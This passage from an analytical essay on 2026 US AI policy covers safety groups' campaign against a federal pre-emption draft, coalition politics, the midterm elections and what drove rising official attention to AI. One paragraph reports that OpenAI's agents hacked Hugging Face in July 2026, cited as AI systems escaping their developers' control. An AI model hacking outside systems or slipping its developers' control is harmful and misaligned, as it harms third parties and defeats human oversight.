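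Prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht wrote that the ads ignored the draft's safety rules and linked pre-emption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ad showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

He thought the groups were making two bets. They expected to get a better offer as AI became more important to voters, so they wanted to defeat a premature deal quickly. They were also tied to the alliance that had beaten the moratorium in 2025. Child safety organisations, unions and populists had joined it to protect state laws, and most of them would never trade those laws for rules on advanced models. The alliance was good at stopping a bill, but its members had not agreed on what they would accept instead.

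If Leicht is right, this is a clear drawback of campaigning. An adviser working alone could have privately told Trahan which parts of the draft to strengthen. A group that has asked unions and parents to defend state laws can't easily tell them a year later that some of those laws are expendable. Leicht also worried that the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition on privacy or copyright might keep quiet after seeing what happened to Trahan.

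There are reasons to discount his account. He admitted that he liked the draft, and he thought it would probably have failed anyway. The groups may have rejected it on its merits, not because of their allies. Child safety groups and unions would have fought pre-emption even if no AI safety group had campaigned, so Trahan would have faced much of the same opposition. Quiet negotiation has also produced bad deals, including the free permits that environmentalists conceded to polluters in 2009.

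A broad coalition can compromise if its members prepare for it, as the health reformers of HCAN did. The alliance against the moratorium had formed in a few weeks to block it, and nobody had asked its members to settle their priorities. Leicht suggested that donors fund many separate safety organisations, some of which could support a deal while others attacked it.

The groups' decision to wait looked better after the November elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the Democrats' victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely. But Trump was still president and could veto a bill, and the Democrats were divided. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, pointed out that very different kinds of Democrats had won and expected them to split over what to do.

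### What the safety groups caused

Politicians took AI much more seriously in November 2026 than they had in 2024, but the safety groups' campaigns probably explain only part of the change. Hashim and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their decision. They argued that AI mattered because it added to concerns about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026), a columnist who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gave more weight to anger at the Trump administration's closeness to large technology companies.

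Little of this depended on the safety groups, as the opposition to data centres shows. Gina Hinojosa became governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Residents had organised the opposition themselves. Safety groups and their funds used the issue in 2026, but mostly after it had become popular.

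In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, giving campaigners a real example of AI systems escaping their developers' control. Officials could also now hear warnings from Anthropic, a company with every reason to play down the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, and Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the company's statements about catastrophic risk while criticising its plan to sell shares to the public.

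The Trump administration also acted without trusting the safety movement. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of AI models, and asked the defence official Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. Leicht had earlier cited Michael as an official nobody could mistake for an effective altruist. The meeting came three months after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that events influenced the administration more than advocates did.

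These causes are partly connected. Safety groups had spent years persuading company leaders to take the risk of extinction seriously, and had obtained their signatures in 2023. People who had heard the argument about AI escaping control would also have understood the Hugging Face attack differently from people who hadn't. The groups didn't cause the attack, but they may have influenced how officials and voters interpreted it.

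The groups' influence is easiest to trace in the text of the proposed laws. The drafters of the Great American AI Act used ideas that were already available, much as Ezra Klein had expected, and took their safety rules from state laws. One of the strongest of these was California's SB 53, the successor to Wiener's SB 1047. Insiders had worked out many of the ideas in the state laws, and a public campaign had made SB 1047 famous. Bannon's listeners, most of whom had probably never heard of SB 53, helped keep the states free to pass such laws.
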